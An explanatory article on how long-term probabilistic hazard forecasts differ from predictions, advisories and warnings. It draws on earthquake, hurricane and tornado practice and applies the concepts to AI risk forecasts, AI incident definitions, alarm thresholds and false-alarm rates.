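# Communicating long-term probabilistic AI risk forecasts without implying incident predictions

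## What separates a hazard forecast from a prediction and a warning?

A long-term hazard forecast gives the probability that a defined kind of harmful event will happen in a defined area over years or decades. The US Geological Survey's *What is the probability that an earthquake will occur* gives a 72% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area within the next 30 years. The agency also issues ShakeAlert messages, which reach phones in California, Oregon and Washington after an earthquake has started, seconds to tens of seconds before the shaking arrives. A family that reads the forecast can anchor its bookcases and store water over the coming month, while an alert leaves only enough time to crawl under a table.

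News coverage can blur the difference. By early September 2026, USGS had recalculated the Bay Area figure at the request of the *San Francisco Chronicle* and arrived at 74.1%, as Quarnstrom reported in *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake* (2026). The figure rose because no such earthquake had struck since the 2014 calculation and stress on the faults had kept building. ABC7 News, in *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing*, said experts were "sounding the alarm", but a rise of about two percentage points in a 30-year probability does not call for any immediate precaution that wasn't already worth taking last year. The Chinese-language World Journal, in *灣區未來30年大地震機率74.1%*, was more careful and explained that the figure does not mean an earthquake at any particular time, though the same article repeated a remark from federal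 geologists that a major one is only a matter of time.

### Two vocabularies in earthquake science

*Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen, Gasparini and colleagues, 2011) sharply distinguishes forecasts from predictions. It is the report of the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting (ICEF), which Italy's civil protection department appointed after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. The report defines a prediction as a deterministic statement that an earthquake will or will not occur in a particular region, time window and magnitude range. A prediction that an earthquake will occur is an alarm, a prediction that none will occur is an "anti-alarm", and either turns out right or wrong. An official who tells a town that it is safe this week has therefore made a prediction, and needs the same kind of knowledge to support it as someone who tells the town to evacuate.

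For ICEF, a forecast gives a probability greater than zero and less than one, so it always leaves both outcomes open. In *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes?*, the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network notes that a 60% chance of rain on Saturday also means a 40% chance that it stays dry. Likewise, the Bay Area figure of 74.1% leaves roughly a one-in-four chance of no earthquake of that size in three decades.

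ICEF sorts forecasts by how long a period they cover. Short-term forecasts cover days and weeks and rely mainly on the tendency of earthquakes to cluster, as aftershocks do around a large earthquake. Long-term forecasts cover years to decades. They shape building codes and the strengthening of older buildings, and ICEF judged them civil protection's most important forecasting tool. Medium-term forecasts cover the months and years in between.

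Scientists turned to probabilities because prediction had failed. The commission reviewed decades of work on "diagnostic precursors", signals that would show an earthquake was very likely to follow, such as radon in groundwater, changes in electrical conductivity and odd animal behaviour. It found no successful short-term prediction scheme among them. According to USGS's *Can you predict earthquakes?*, nobody has ever predicted a major earthquake, and the agency does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. USGS requires a prediction to specify the date and time, the location and the magnitude. Without all three, a self-declared predictor is almost certain to be right, for example by saying that a magnitude 4 earthquake will occur somewhere in the United States in the next 30 days. Calling an earthquake "a matter of time" has the same defect, and the Pacific Northwest network considers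 it true but useless to say that a very active fault will eventually produce a large earthquake.

USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* distinguishes four terms. An early warning goes out after an earthquake has begun. A "forecast" covers a short window, and USGS generally uses the word only for aftershocks. "Probabilities" are the long-term chances of earthquakes, which seismologists mostly derive from the average rate of past earthquakes. A prediction states when and where an earthquake will happen and how large it will be.

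ICEF and USGS use the word "forecast" differently. What ICEF calls a long-term forecast, USGS calls a probability, and USGS reserves "forecast" for the short periods that ICEF would label short-term. USGS does not follow this rule strictly, since its 30-year figures come from a model named the Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast. It also writes of an earthquake "forecast" in China several decades ago, when small earthquakes and restless animals led many people to sleep outdoors, which saved them. In ICEF's terms, a statement that leads people to sleep outdoors looks more like a prediction or a warning. The sections below follow ICEF in using "forecast" for probabilities over any period and "long-term forecast" for those over periods of several years to many decades.

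### The hurricane outlook and the hurricane warning

Weather agencies face the same problem with hurricanes, although they can see a storm coming in the last few days. Each year the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes an outlook for the Atlantic hurricane season, which would count as a medium-term forecast on ICEF's scale. In its 6 August update, NOAA (2026) gave a 75% chance of a below-normal season, 20% of a near-normal one and 5% of an above-normal one, with 7 to 13 named storms. NOAA states near the top that the outlook "is not a seasonal hurricane landfall forecast" and does not predict activity for any particular location. It explains that where a hurricane comes ashore depends on the weather patterns around it as it approaches, which forecasters can usually predict only within several days of landfall.

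A 75% chance of a below-normal hurricane season is not an all-clear, and NOAA tries to keep people from treating it as one. NOAA's *Early preparation essential to staying safe all season* (2026), which gave the first version of the outlook in May, put the chance at 55% and included a reminder from Ken Graham, the director of the National Weather Service, that a single storm can make for a very bad season. The increase to 75% in August does not show that the May forecast was wrong, because forecasters had since learned more about El Niño, the warming of the Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes.

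The National Weather Service's *Hurricane and Tropical Storm Watches, Warnings, Advisories and Outlooks* distinguishes a watch, which means that hurricane conditions are possible on a stretch of coast, from a warning, which means that forecasters expect them there. The National Hurricane Center issues a watch 48 hours before it anticipates winds of tropical-storm force, and a warning 36 hours before. It times both to the arrival of these winds, which are weaker than a hurricane's, because preparing outdoors becomes unsafe once they start. It can also issue a warning before a storm has finished forming if it expects dangerous conditions on land.

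NOAA's *What is the difference between a hurricane watch and a warning?* advises people to prepare their homes and review their evacuation plans during a hurricane watch. During a warning, it advises them to complete their preparations and leave immediately if local officials direct them to.

Here, "advisory" means a notice that the short-term probability of an event is higher than usual, without any claim that the event will occur. The National Weather Service, however, uses the word for a routine bulletin on a storm's position and strength, issued at least every six hours. A hurricane watch is closer to the meaning here. A moderate earthquake might also prompt such an advisory. USGS estimates that, worldwide, an earthquake has about a 5% chance of being followed by a larger one nearby within a week. That is far above the usual probability for a given week, but still low.

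| | What the issuer claims | Period | Who issues it | Action it supports | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term forecast | A defined event has a stated probability, above zero and below one | Several years to many decades | Scientific agencies, research groups | Building codes, retrofits, emergency plans | A mismatch between probabilities and frequencies over many forecasts; rarely a single outcome |
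| Advisory | The probability is higher than usual for now | Typically days to weeks | Scientific or civil protection agencies | Checking plans and supplies, putting staff on call | The same kind of mismatch, over many advisories |
| Warning | Harm is under way or expected soon | Seconds for earthquakes, a day or two for hurricanes | Agencies with a duty to alert the public | Taking cover, evacuating | The harm does not arrive within the stated period |
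| Prediction | A defined event will, or will not, occur | Whatever window the predictor names | For earthquakes, no scientific agency | Evacuation or an all-clear, if anyone could rely on it | A single failure |

The last column matters most to anyone who wants to hold a forecaster to account. A single outcome can't confirm or refute the 74.1% probability for the Bay Area, whether a large earthquake strikes next week or none occurs before the 2050s, and a second trial would require another 30-year period. NOAA's forecast is easier to check. NOAA expects the season's activity to fall within its stated ranges in 7 out of 10 seasons with similar conditions, so a critic with enough seasons on record can count how often it does. Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called reliability. ICEF wanted forecasters to test their models for reliability and for skill, which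 is how much better a method performs than a stated reference, such as the established long-term forecast.

Unlike a forecast or a prediction, a warning calls for action. The agency issuing it may privately estimate a probability of 60% or 90%, and it has to decide whether that is high enough to justify the cost of a possibly unnecessary evacuation. ICEF recommended that authorities set these thresholds in advance by weighing costs and benefits.

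### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability can be uncertain in two ways, and a die can illustrate both. If everyone knows the die is fair, the chance of a six is one in six, and studying the die further will not improve that estimate. The remaining uncertainty comes from chance variation in the throw, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty.

Now suppose that the die comes from a box of two. One is fair and the other has a hidden weight that makes it land on six half the time, and nobody knows which one is on the table. The chance of a six on the first throw is the average of 1/6 and 1/2, which is 1/3. Some of this uncertainty still comes from the throw, but the rest is epistemic, meaning that it comes from not knowing which die is being thrown, and evidence can reduce it. Three sixes in a row have a probability of 1/8 with the weighted die and 1/216 with the fair one, a ratio of 27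 to 1. An observer who sees them should put the probability that the die is weighted at 27/28, and the chance of another six at about 49%.

An observer who knows that a die lands on six exactly a third of the time would also have said 1/3 before the first throw, and would still say 1/3 after three sixes. The two observers' first forecasts are identical, but this observer's rests on much firmer knowledge.

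The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. A physicist who could measure the hand's speed and the angle of release would treat some of the uncertainty about the throw as epistemic, because measurement could reduce it. This is why careful definitions of aleatory uncertainty refer to a system *as modelled*.

Real forecasts contain both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. NOAA notes that the same general conditions can produce many short-lived storms or fewer, longer-lived and more intense ones. This uncertainty is aleatory at the scale of a season. NOAA also warns that a very strong El Niño might affect the Atlantic in ways that nobody has yet observed, which is epistemic uncertainty because the model may not hold. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network acknowledges that earthquake estimates involve some guesswork, since scientists often know of only a few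 past earthquakes on a given fault, and sometimes only one. Around Puget Sound, they narrow the range by using satellite positioning to track how fast the region is being squeezed. The accumulated strain can account for only so many earthquakes in 10,000 years, and this "budget" rules out some of the higher and lower guesses.

### AI risk forecasts and AI incidents

An AI risk forecast is a probability, or a range of probabilities, for a defined harm from AI within a defined period. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records), asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster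 70% and the general public 35%. Like the long-term forecast for the Bay Area, this one gives a threshold, a deadline and a probability but does not specify which system will fail, where or in what year. The gap between 35% and 70% is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, since all three groups were judging the same future.

An AI incident, by contrast, has already happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) proposed a definition in OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), after more than 18 months of deliberation among experts and officials. As OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the wording, an incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system malfunctions, or people develop or use one, and this "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

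- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If an automated car fails to detect a pedestrian and injures her, the OECD calls that an "AI incident". If the car stops just short of her, the OECD calls the event an "AI hazard" because it was potentially harmful. In earthquake science, by contrast, a region's hazard is a standing condition that exists even on days without earthquakes. The OECD lets each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address, so legal definitions can be narrower or wider than its own. The pedestrian's injury fully meets the OECD's definition of an incident, but the event to which the panel gave a 62% probability requires 50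 deaths.

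## What does a long-term probability say about the next year, week or day?

USGS gives a 60% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the Los Angeles region within 30 years. Calculating the chance for this year or the coming weekend from that figure requires an assumption about how the hazard is spread over the 30 years. The simplest assumption is that it is spread evenly.

### The constant-rate formula

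A hazard rate, written λ, is the expected number of events per unit of time. Suppose that λ stays the same throughout a period T, and that an earthquake in one month makes another neither more nor less likely in the next. Cut T into a large number n of equal slices. The chance of an event in any one slice is about λT/n, so the chance that the slice passes quietly is 1 − λT/n. The slices are independent, so the chance that all of them pass quietly is (1 − λT/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter, this product approaches exp(−λT), where exp is the exponential function. The probability of at least one event is what remains:

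P = 1 − exp(−λT)

For Los Angeles, P is 0.60 and T is 30 years, so exp(−30λ) = 0.40 and λ is about 0.031 a year. The same rate can be used to calculate a probability for any other period.

| Period | Expected number of earthquakes | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.00008 | 0.008%, or about 1 in 12,000 |
| 1 week | 0.0006 | 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 year | 0.031 | 3% |
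| 10 years | 0.31 | 26% |
| 30 years | 0.92 | 60% |
| 100 years | 3.1 | 95% |

Over short periods, the expected number of such earthquakes and the probability of at least one are almost equal. The gap grows over longer periods because some contain more than one earthquake. At this rate, a 30-year period has a 40% chance of no such earthquake, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 23% chance of two or more. Dividing 60% by 30 gives 2% a year, which is too low by a third.

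Every row of the table describes the same hazard, but the choice of time window can change how people react to it. Oregon State University's *Memories of the Future*, a chapter on earthquake forecasting, explains that forecasters commonly choose 30 to 50 years because this is close to the length of a mortgage and within the attention span of politicians and the public. A one-year probability would look too small to interest a state legislature, and people might not take a 100-year one seriously.

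The rate usually comes from counting past earthquakes. Where a fault has no recorded history, USGS estimates the rate from how fast the fault's two sides slip past each other. If an earthquake of the assumed size needs 2 metres of slip and the fault accumulates 5 millimetres a year, reaching 2 metres takes 400 years, which gives a rate of 0.0025 earthquakes a year.

The 0.031 for Los Angeles is only the constant annual rate that would produce the same 30-year probability as the forecast. Field, Biasi and colleagues (2015), in *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*, averaged 5,760 versions of their model, most of which let a fault's probability depend on when it last ruptured. That average is 1.14 times the average of the constant-rate versions alone, which is therefore about 53%, or 2.5% a year. The 30-year probabilities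 from individual versions range from 28% to 92%, or about 1% to 8% a year at a constant rate. Even this range may be too narrow. Field and colleagues decided against giving 95% confidence bounds because the bounds would imply that their set of models included every viable one, and they knew it did not.

### Return periods and "due" earthquakes

Engineers often express a rate as a return period, the average time between events (1/λ). Building codes have long used earthquake shaking with a "10% chance in 50 years". Setting P to 0.10 and T to 50 gives a rate of about 0.0021 a year and a return period of about 475 years. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and a 26% chance of occurring at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

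The formula does not space 100-year floods evenly, although the name suggests a regular schedule. For any hazard, the chance of at least one event within a single return period is 63%, so more than a third of such periods pass without one. Two 100-year floods can also strike the same river within a decade. The chance is about 0.5%, so this should happen on about five of every thousand rivers that flood independently.

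A long-term probability does not mean that an event is due. If the rate is constant, the chance of an event does not depend on how long it has been since the last one. If Los Angeles goes 29 years without a magnitude 6.7 earthquake, the chance of one in the thirtieth year is still 3%, and the chance for the 30 years after that is still 60%. The forecaster chose the 30-year period for convenience, and an earthquake does not become more likely as the period nears its end.

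A decade without such an earthquake does not refute the forecast either, because the chance of one is 74% if the 60% figure is right. A quiet decade is weak evidence about which version of the model is closest to the truth, and a reason to shift some weight between versions. Assuming constant rates, its probability is 90% under the version with the lowest forecast and 43% under the version with the highest, so it favours the lowest over the highest by about two to one.

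A forecast close to certainty is much easier to discredit. At Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas Fault in central California, moderate earthquakes struck in 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, and old newspaper reports pointed to others in 1857 and 1881. The average interval was about 22 years. According to Oregon State University, USGS filled the area with instruments and put the chance of another such earthquake between 1987 and 1993 at 95%. None came until 2004. A constant rate of one earthquake per 22 years would have given a 24% chance of an earthquake in a six-year window and a 76% chance of none, while the USGS forecast gave a 5% chance of none. As with the weighted die, the evidence therefore favoured the constant rate over the USGS forecast by about 15 to 1.

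The chapter compares the scientists at Parkfield to a man waiting for a bus due at noon. At twenty past, he may think the bus must be about to arrive. He may also start to suspect an accident along the route, in which case a longer wait makes the bus less likely to come soon. Parkfield's equivalent of the accident may have been a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in 1983 near Coalinga, to the east, which could have redistributed the stress on the San Andreas.

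The idea that an earthquake can be "due" has also done badly in wider tests. In the 1970s, seismologists identified "seismic gaps" around the Pacific, stretches of plate boundary that had gone longer than their neighbours without a large earthquake, and expected them to rupture next. In the early 1990s, Yan Kagan and Dave Jackson of the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the gaps named in 1979 with the earthquakes of the following ten years and found a poor match. Some gaps ruptured, but earthquakes also struck where nobody had expected them.

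### Why hazard maps make poor short-term forecasts

USGS publishes national maps of earthquake hazard. Its *Can the National Seismic Hazard Maps be used as an earthquake forecast* answers "Not really" to the question of whether the maps can also forecast the near future. The maps cover periods of several years to several decades, and the model behind them bases all its probabilities on the average rate of earthquakes over long periods. The observed number of earthquakes can be expected to differ more from that average over shorter periods.

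The Los Angeles rate shows how quickly the average becomes a poor guide to the actual count as the period shortens. A thousand years would contain about 31 earthquakes of magnitude 6.7 or more, and chance would typically move the count up or down by five or six. Thirty years would contain 0.92 on average, and the typical variation is as large as the average itself. In a single week the count is almost always zero, and in the rare week with one earthquake, it is about 1,700 times the average.

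Earthquakes also cluster, contrary to the formula's assumption. The 0.06% for one week is an average of the few weeks that follow a sizeable earthquake, when the probability is much higher, and the many ordinary weeks, when it is somewhat lower. A resident who felt a strong jolt yesterday has information that this average doesn't take into account.

### When the rate changes

If the rate changes over time, the forecaster replaces λT with Λ, the area under the rate curve over the whole period, which gives P = 1 − exp(−Λ).

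A changing rate makes it much less secure to infer a short-term probability from a long-term one. An invented hazard might have a 60% chance of causing an event within 30 years and a rate that doubles every five years. Its probability would be about 0.2% in the first year and 11% in the last, while a hazard with a constant rate and the same 30-year probability would have a 3% probability in both. Someone who knows only the 30-year figure cannot tell the two hazards apart. This matters for AI because the rate may change within a few years.

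Elastic rebound is the best-known reason for a changing earthquake rate on California's faults. According to this theory, which Harry Reid proposed in the early twentieth century, a large earthquake releases the stress on a fault, so the probability of another falls and then rises as stress builds again. Field and colleagues calculated each rupture's probability from the time since the last one, the average interval, and how irregular the intervals are. For the many faults whose last rupture nobody has dated, they used weaker evidence. Reliable records begin around 1875, so a fault with no known earthquake has probably not ruptured since then.

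The ratio of the new probability to the long-term one is the probability gain. The Coachella section of the San Andreas has a gain of 1.86 in the model, which raises its 30-year probability of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake from about 14% to 27%. It last ruptured in about 1680, and by 2014 it had been quiet for nearly twice its average interval, so someone who expects earthquakes on a schedule would consider it long overdue. At the other extreme, the small Kickapoo fault ruptured in 1992 and has a gain of 0.22. In a model of this kind, the probability rises as a fault stays quiet, which is why the Bay Area figure rose from 72% to 74.1% after twelve years.

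Scientists still disagree about how far to trust elastic rebound. Field and colleagues acknowledged that limited data had kept the theory from being definitively confirmed for large earthquakes. They gave the constant-rate model a weight of 20%, partly because some participants considered the theory unverified. They settled the weights after an informal poll at a review meeting. Giving some weight to a constant rate seems prudent given Parkfield and the seismic gaps.

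Gains over days can be far larger. In ICEF's example, a probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, a gain of 100. A headline could truthfully report that the danger had increased a hundredfold, even though there was still a 99% chance that the event would not happen. A forecast therefore has to report the gain and the resulting probability together. Even a modest long-term gain can mislead on its own. The Eureka Peak fault in southern California has a gain of 1.75, one of the highest in the state, but a 30-year probability of about 0.02%.

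The short-term chance of an earthquake most often rises because another earthquake has just happened. Worldwide, an earthquake has an average 5% chance of being followed by a larger one nearby within a week. That chance is higher in an active sequence and lower in a quiet one, according to USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock*. *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California* (1985) found that an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more in that region had a similar 6% chance of being followed by a larger one within five days and 10 kilometres. The larger earthquake was most likely to happen within the first hour, so much of the added probability may be gone before an agency can finish a statement about it.

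A "larger" earthquake may not be a damaging one. The 1985 study found that an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more had less than a 1% chance of leading to one of magnitude 5 or more, while an earthquake that had already reached magnitude 5 had about a 6.5% chance of doing so. If a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck near Los Angeles, any larger earthquake would reach the threshold of the long-term forecast. Based on the worldwide average, the probability of an earthquake that large in the coming week would rise from 0.06% to about 5%, a factor of roughly 85. That would justify an advisory, although nothing larger would follow in 19 cases out of 20.

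Nobody can identify a foreshock until the larger earthquake has happened. In 2011, seismologists called a magnitude 7.3 earthquake off Japan the mainshock until a magnitude 9.1 followed two days later, according to USGS. Many large earthquakes have no foreshocks. About half of California's biggest earthquakes had them, according to an older USGS text preserved in the American Geosciences Institute's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock*.

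After a significant earthquake, USGS publishes probabilities of further ones for the next day, week, month and year. Aftershocks generally become less frequent with time, but the one-year probability is higher than the one-day probability because, as USGS points out, the year includes the first day. A reader who overlooks the different time windows could conclude that the danger is growing. The probability also depends on the size threshold. In July 2019, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, California, followed a day later by a 7.1. Live Science's *SoCal Has An 8% Chance of Another Huge Quake This Week* then reported an 8% chance of another earthquake of magnitude 6 or more that week, but a chance of 1% or less for magnitude 7 or more.

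### From rupture rates to building codes

An engineer designing an apartment block has little use for next week's earthquake probability, but needs to know how strong the shaking at the site might be over the decades the building will stand. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates this by combining a rupture forecast, which covers where and how often faults might slip, with a ground-motion model, which estimates the shaking that each rupture would cause. The Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC), which helped build one such rupture forecast, explains both models in *Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*.

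The rupture forecast is a long list of possible earthquakes with a yearly rate for each. UCERF3 lists more than 250,000 on California's faults, including ruptures that jump from one fault to another. The rates of the largest ones are the hardest to estimate because so few have occurred. Seismologists can start from the Gutenberg-Richter relationship, an observed pattern in which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Because small earthquakes are common, they can fit this pattern to a few years of records and extend it to larger sizes.

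Extending the line too far gives implausible results. If a region has one magnitude 7 earthquake every ten years, the line implies a magnitude 10 every 10,000 years, but no known earthquake has exceeded 9.5. According to Oregon State University, Roy Hyndman and his associates at Canada's Pacific Geoscience Centre therefore bent the line for Puget Sound downwards towards a maximum of 7.3 to 7.7, and estimated one magnitude 7 about every 400 years. Along the San Andreas fault, the line can instead underestimate large earthquakes. The stretches that broke in 1857 and 1906 now produce very few small earthquakes, so a forecaster who relied on recent small events would rate the most dangerous stretches as the safest.

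The ground-motion model then gives the probability that each rupture will cause shaking above a chosen level at a site. That probability depends on the earthquake's magnitude, its distance and the local soil. The analyst multiplies it by the rupture's yearly rate, then adds the results for all ruptures to get the yearly rate at which shaking from any source exceeds the chosen level at the site.

A hypothetical site has two faults. The smaller fault ruptures once a century on average, and each rupture has a 30% chance of causing shaking above 0.2 g at the site (g is the acceleration of gravity), a 5% chance of shaking above 0.4 g and a 1% chance of shaking above 0.6 g. The larger fault ruptures once every 500 years on average, with chances of 80%, 40% and 10% for the same three levels.

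| Shaking exceeds | Yearly rate from smaller fault | Yearly rate from larger fault | Total yearly rate | Return period | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g | 0.0030 | 0.0016 | 0.0046 | about 220 years | 21% |
| 0.4 g | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | about 770 years | 6% |
| 0.6 g | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | about 3,300 years | 1.5% |

The total rate, plotted against the level of shaking, is the site's hazard curve. The last column uses the constant-rate formula, with shaking above a given level as the event. The smaller fault contributes most at 0.2 g because it ruptures five times as often as the larger one, but the larger fault contributes most at 0.4 g and above.

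To make a map, the analyst repeats the calculation at thousands of sites and reads each curve at the same probability. A common choice is a 2% chance of exceedance in 50 years, which corresponds to a return period of about 2,475 years. At the invented site, this gives shaking of roughly 0.56 g, while 10% in 50 years would give about 0.32 g. Roughly speaking, a building code then requires a new building to withstand the shaking that the map shows for its location. Society has to decide how much protection to require, since designing for rarer shaking makes buildings safer but more expensive.

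No step of this calculation uses the date of a future earthquake. A frame built to withstand 0.56 g will withstand it in the building's second year or its forty-eighth, and a reliable date would not help a builder who has to pour the foundations now. Knowing how long a fault has been quiet also changes rather little. For California, the 2014 national maps used the constant-rate version of UCERF3, although a time-dependent version existed. Field and colleagues mapped the difference between the two and noted that in parts of southeastern California, the change in shaking could be too small to matter for design even where the ratio between them was high.

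Engineers use models of how buildings respond to convert hazard, the probability of shaking, into risk, the probability of damage or loss. The California Earthquake Authority, the state's largest provider of home earthquake insurance, planned to use UCERF3 to evaluate its premiums and the amount of reinsurance it buys. An insurer can set a premium from the average yearly loss without knowing which year will bring the claims. Designers of nuclear power plants may plan for the largest earthquake they consider credible, even if it recurs only once in tens of thousands of years, because a failure would be catastrophic.

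## When does a probability justify an alarm, and what counts as a false one?

A civil protection official has to decide whether this week is dangerous, usually with only a probability to go on, whereas an engineer designing a building for rare earthquake shaking does not. The simplest method is to choose a threshold, P0, in advance and raise the alarm whenever the forecast probability exceeds it. The official then has to justify the choice of P0.

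### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that a precaution costs C whether or not the event happens, and that it avoids a loss L if the event does happen. If the probability of the event is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of pL, while acting has a certain cost of C. Acting is cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, or:

p > C/L

The best threshold for this decision is therefore P0 = C/L. L includes only the loss that the precaution prevents. Evacuating a town protects its people but not its houses, so the value of the houses does not belong in L.

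LeClerc (2014) built a series of experiments around a decision of this kind in a psychology dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. On a night when the temperature may drop below freezing, a road manager can either pay $1,000 to salt the roads or leave them unsalted and pay a $5,000 penalty if it does. The manager should therefore salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%.

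Earthquake probabilities are usually much lower. Suppose a swarm of small earthquakes raises a town's chance of a damaging earthquake to 0.5% for the coming week. If the town sounds an alarm every time this happens, about 199 out of 200 alarms will pass without one. A precaution is still worth taking if the loss it avoids is more than 200 times its cost. The figures in this table are invented, with a life valued at $10 million.

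| Precaution for one week | Cost (C) | Loss avoided if the earthquake happens (L) | Threshold (C/L) | Worth it at 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing heavy objects from the shelf above a bed | $5 of someone's time | $2,500 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Parking fire engines outside, where a collapsing station can't trap them | $2,000 | $2 million | 0.1% | Yes |
| Evacuating the whole town | $700 a person | $10,000 a person | 7% | No |
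| Evacuating only the weakest buildings | $700 a person | $500,000 a person | 0.14% | Yes |

The table assumes that the earthquake would kill one in 1,000 residents if everyone stayed, but one in 20 of those in the weakest buildings. Evacuating everyone fails the test by a factor of 14, while evacuating only the weakest buildings passes easily. A town that knows which buildings are likely to collapse can therefore evacuate those, instead of having to choose between evacuating everyone and evacuating no one.

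A strap that holds a water heater to the wall works for decades, so the relevant probability is that of an earthquake over all those years. If a 0.5% chance this week justifies buying the strap, the long-term forecast almost certainly justified buying it last year. Alarms are most useful for precautions that people can't keep up for long, such as sleeping elsewhere.

The rule compares average costs, so it suits a road manager who faces the same choice every winter night better than a town that could lose everything at once. It also depends on a trustworthy p and a C that includes every cost of acting. If each false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next one, C should include that harm too, which raises the threshold.

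### Why most alarms about rare events are false

ICEF argued that when probabilities stay low, an alarm system must have frequent false alarms, frequent misses or both. Its example of a probability that rises from 0.01% to 1% can show why. In 100,000 weeks of records pooled from many towns, the chance of a damaging earthquake might be 0.01% in each of 99,000 ordinary weeks and 1% in each of 1,000 active weeks. The records should then contain about 20 damaging earthquakes, split about evenly between ordinary and active weeks.

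With a threshold of 0.5%, the towns sound 1,000 alarms, of which about 990 are false, and miss half the earthquakes. With a threshold above 1%, they never sound an alarm, so they have no false alarms but miss every earthquake. With a threshold below 0.01%, the alarm sounds continuously. Choosing a better threshold cannot solve this problem, because if a reliable forecast never goes above 1%, at least 99% of the alarms based on it will be false in the long run.

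LeClerc's road-salting task has the same trade-off at higher probabilities. In one version, the temperature fell below freezing on 18 of 60 nights, and a computer advised salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a set threshold. The last two columns follow from LeClerc's counts.

| Threshold | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Share of alarms that were false | Freezes missed | Total cost of following the advice |
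|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

The 20% threshold costs the least, as the cost-loss rule implies, although nearly two-thirds of its alarms are false. The 40% threshold produces the fewest false alarms but costs the most. A manager who followed it would have spent $10,000 more than one who ignored the forecasts and salted every night. A high share of false alarms therefore does not prove that a warning system is badly run.

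ICEF also pointed out that an alarm carries less information than the forecast behind it. The computer gives the same advice when the chance of freezing is 21% and when it is 51%. Its 20% threshold also suits only people with the road manager's costs. A hospital that could spend $1,000 to prevent a $50,000 loss from stuck ambulances should act at 2%. If forecasters publish the probability, the hospital can apply its own threshold. LeClerc cites field research in which people facing a hurricane objected less to false alarms than to official warnings that ignored their own situations.

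### Three meanings of "false alarm"

In the strict sense, a false alarm is an alarm that is not followed by the event it announced within its stated period. The US National Weather Service applies this test to tornado warnings, counting a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), reported that 74% of the agency's tornado warnings over five years had been false alarms. According to Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a warning also counts as false if officials cannot confirm whether there was a tornado. A correct warning of a weak tornado that nobody saw could therefore be recorded as a false alarm.

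The 74% is a false-alarm ratio, the share of alarms that were false. Dividing the false alarms by all the periods without an event gives a very different number. In the example of the 100,000 weeks, 99% of the alarms were false, but only 1% of the weeks without an earthquake had an alarm. A critic and a defender of the same system could each quote one of these figures accurately.

A low-probability forecast is not a false alarm just because nothing happens, though people also use the term that way. A 0.5% chance of an event in a given week means a 99.5% chance that it won't happen that week. Japan's 2024 advisory announced a raised but small probability of a great earthquake and ended without one. It was not a false alarm in the strict sense, but it would have been if officials had said that the earthquake was coming.

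People also use the term in a third way, for precautions that later look unnecessary. If a town parks its fire engines outside for a week and no earthquake comes, it has spent the $2,000 without any benefit. The decision was still right if the probability was above the threshold, just as a homeowner whose house does not burn down was right to insure it. To fault the decision, a critic has to show that the town should have known at the time that the probability was lower, or that the precaution would cost more or protect less than it assumed. The same test applies when an AI developer tightens its safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, and later finds that the model lacks it.

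The public does not use the term consistently either. Trainor and colleagues asked 804 people in areas with recent tornadoes or tornado warnings to describe a false alarm. About 41% described a reasonable warning that turned out to be wrong, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning without just cause, and their explanations ranged from a spotter's honest mistake to deliberate lies. About 7% described a siren test or malfunction, and 2% said false alarms did not exist. So when an official calls a sensible precaution a "false alarm", many people may think the official is admitting to incompetence or dishonesty.

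### What outcomes reveal about a forecast

To check whether forecasts are reliable, a tester counts how often the event followed when the forecaster said 5%, then does the same for 10%, 20% and so on. This takes a long time for rare events. A forecaster who gives a 0.5% chance every week for 200 weeks should expect one event, but even if the forecasts are perfectly reliable, there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. A tester therefore can't tell from four years of weekly forecasts for one town whether the right figure was 0.5% or 1%. Seismologists can shorten the wait by pooling forecasts for many places, as long as the same method produced them all.

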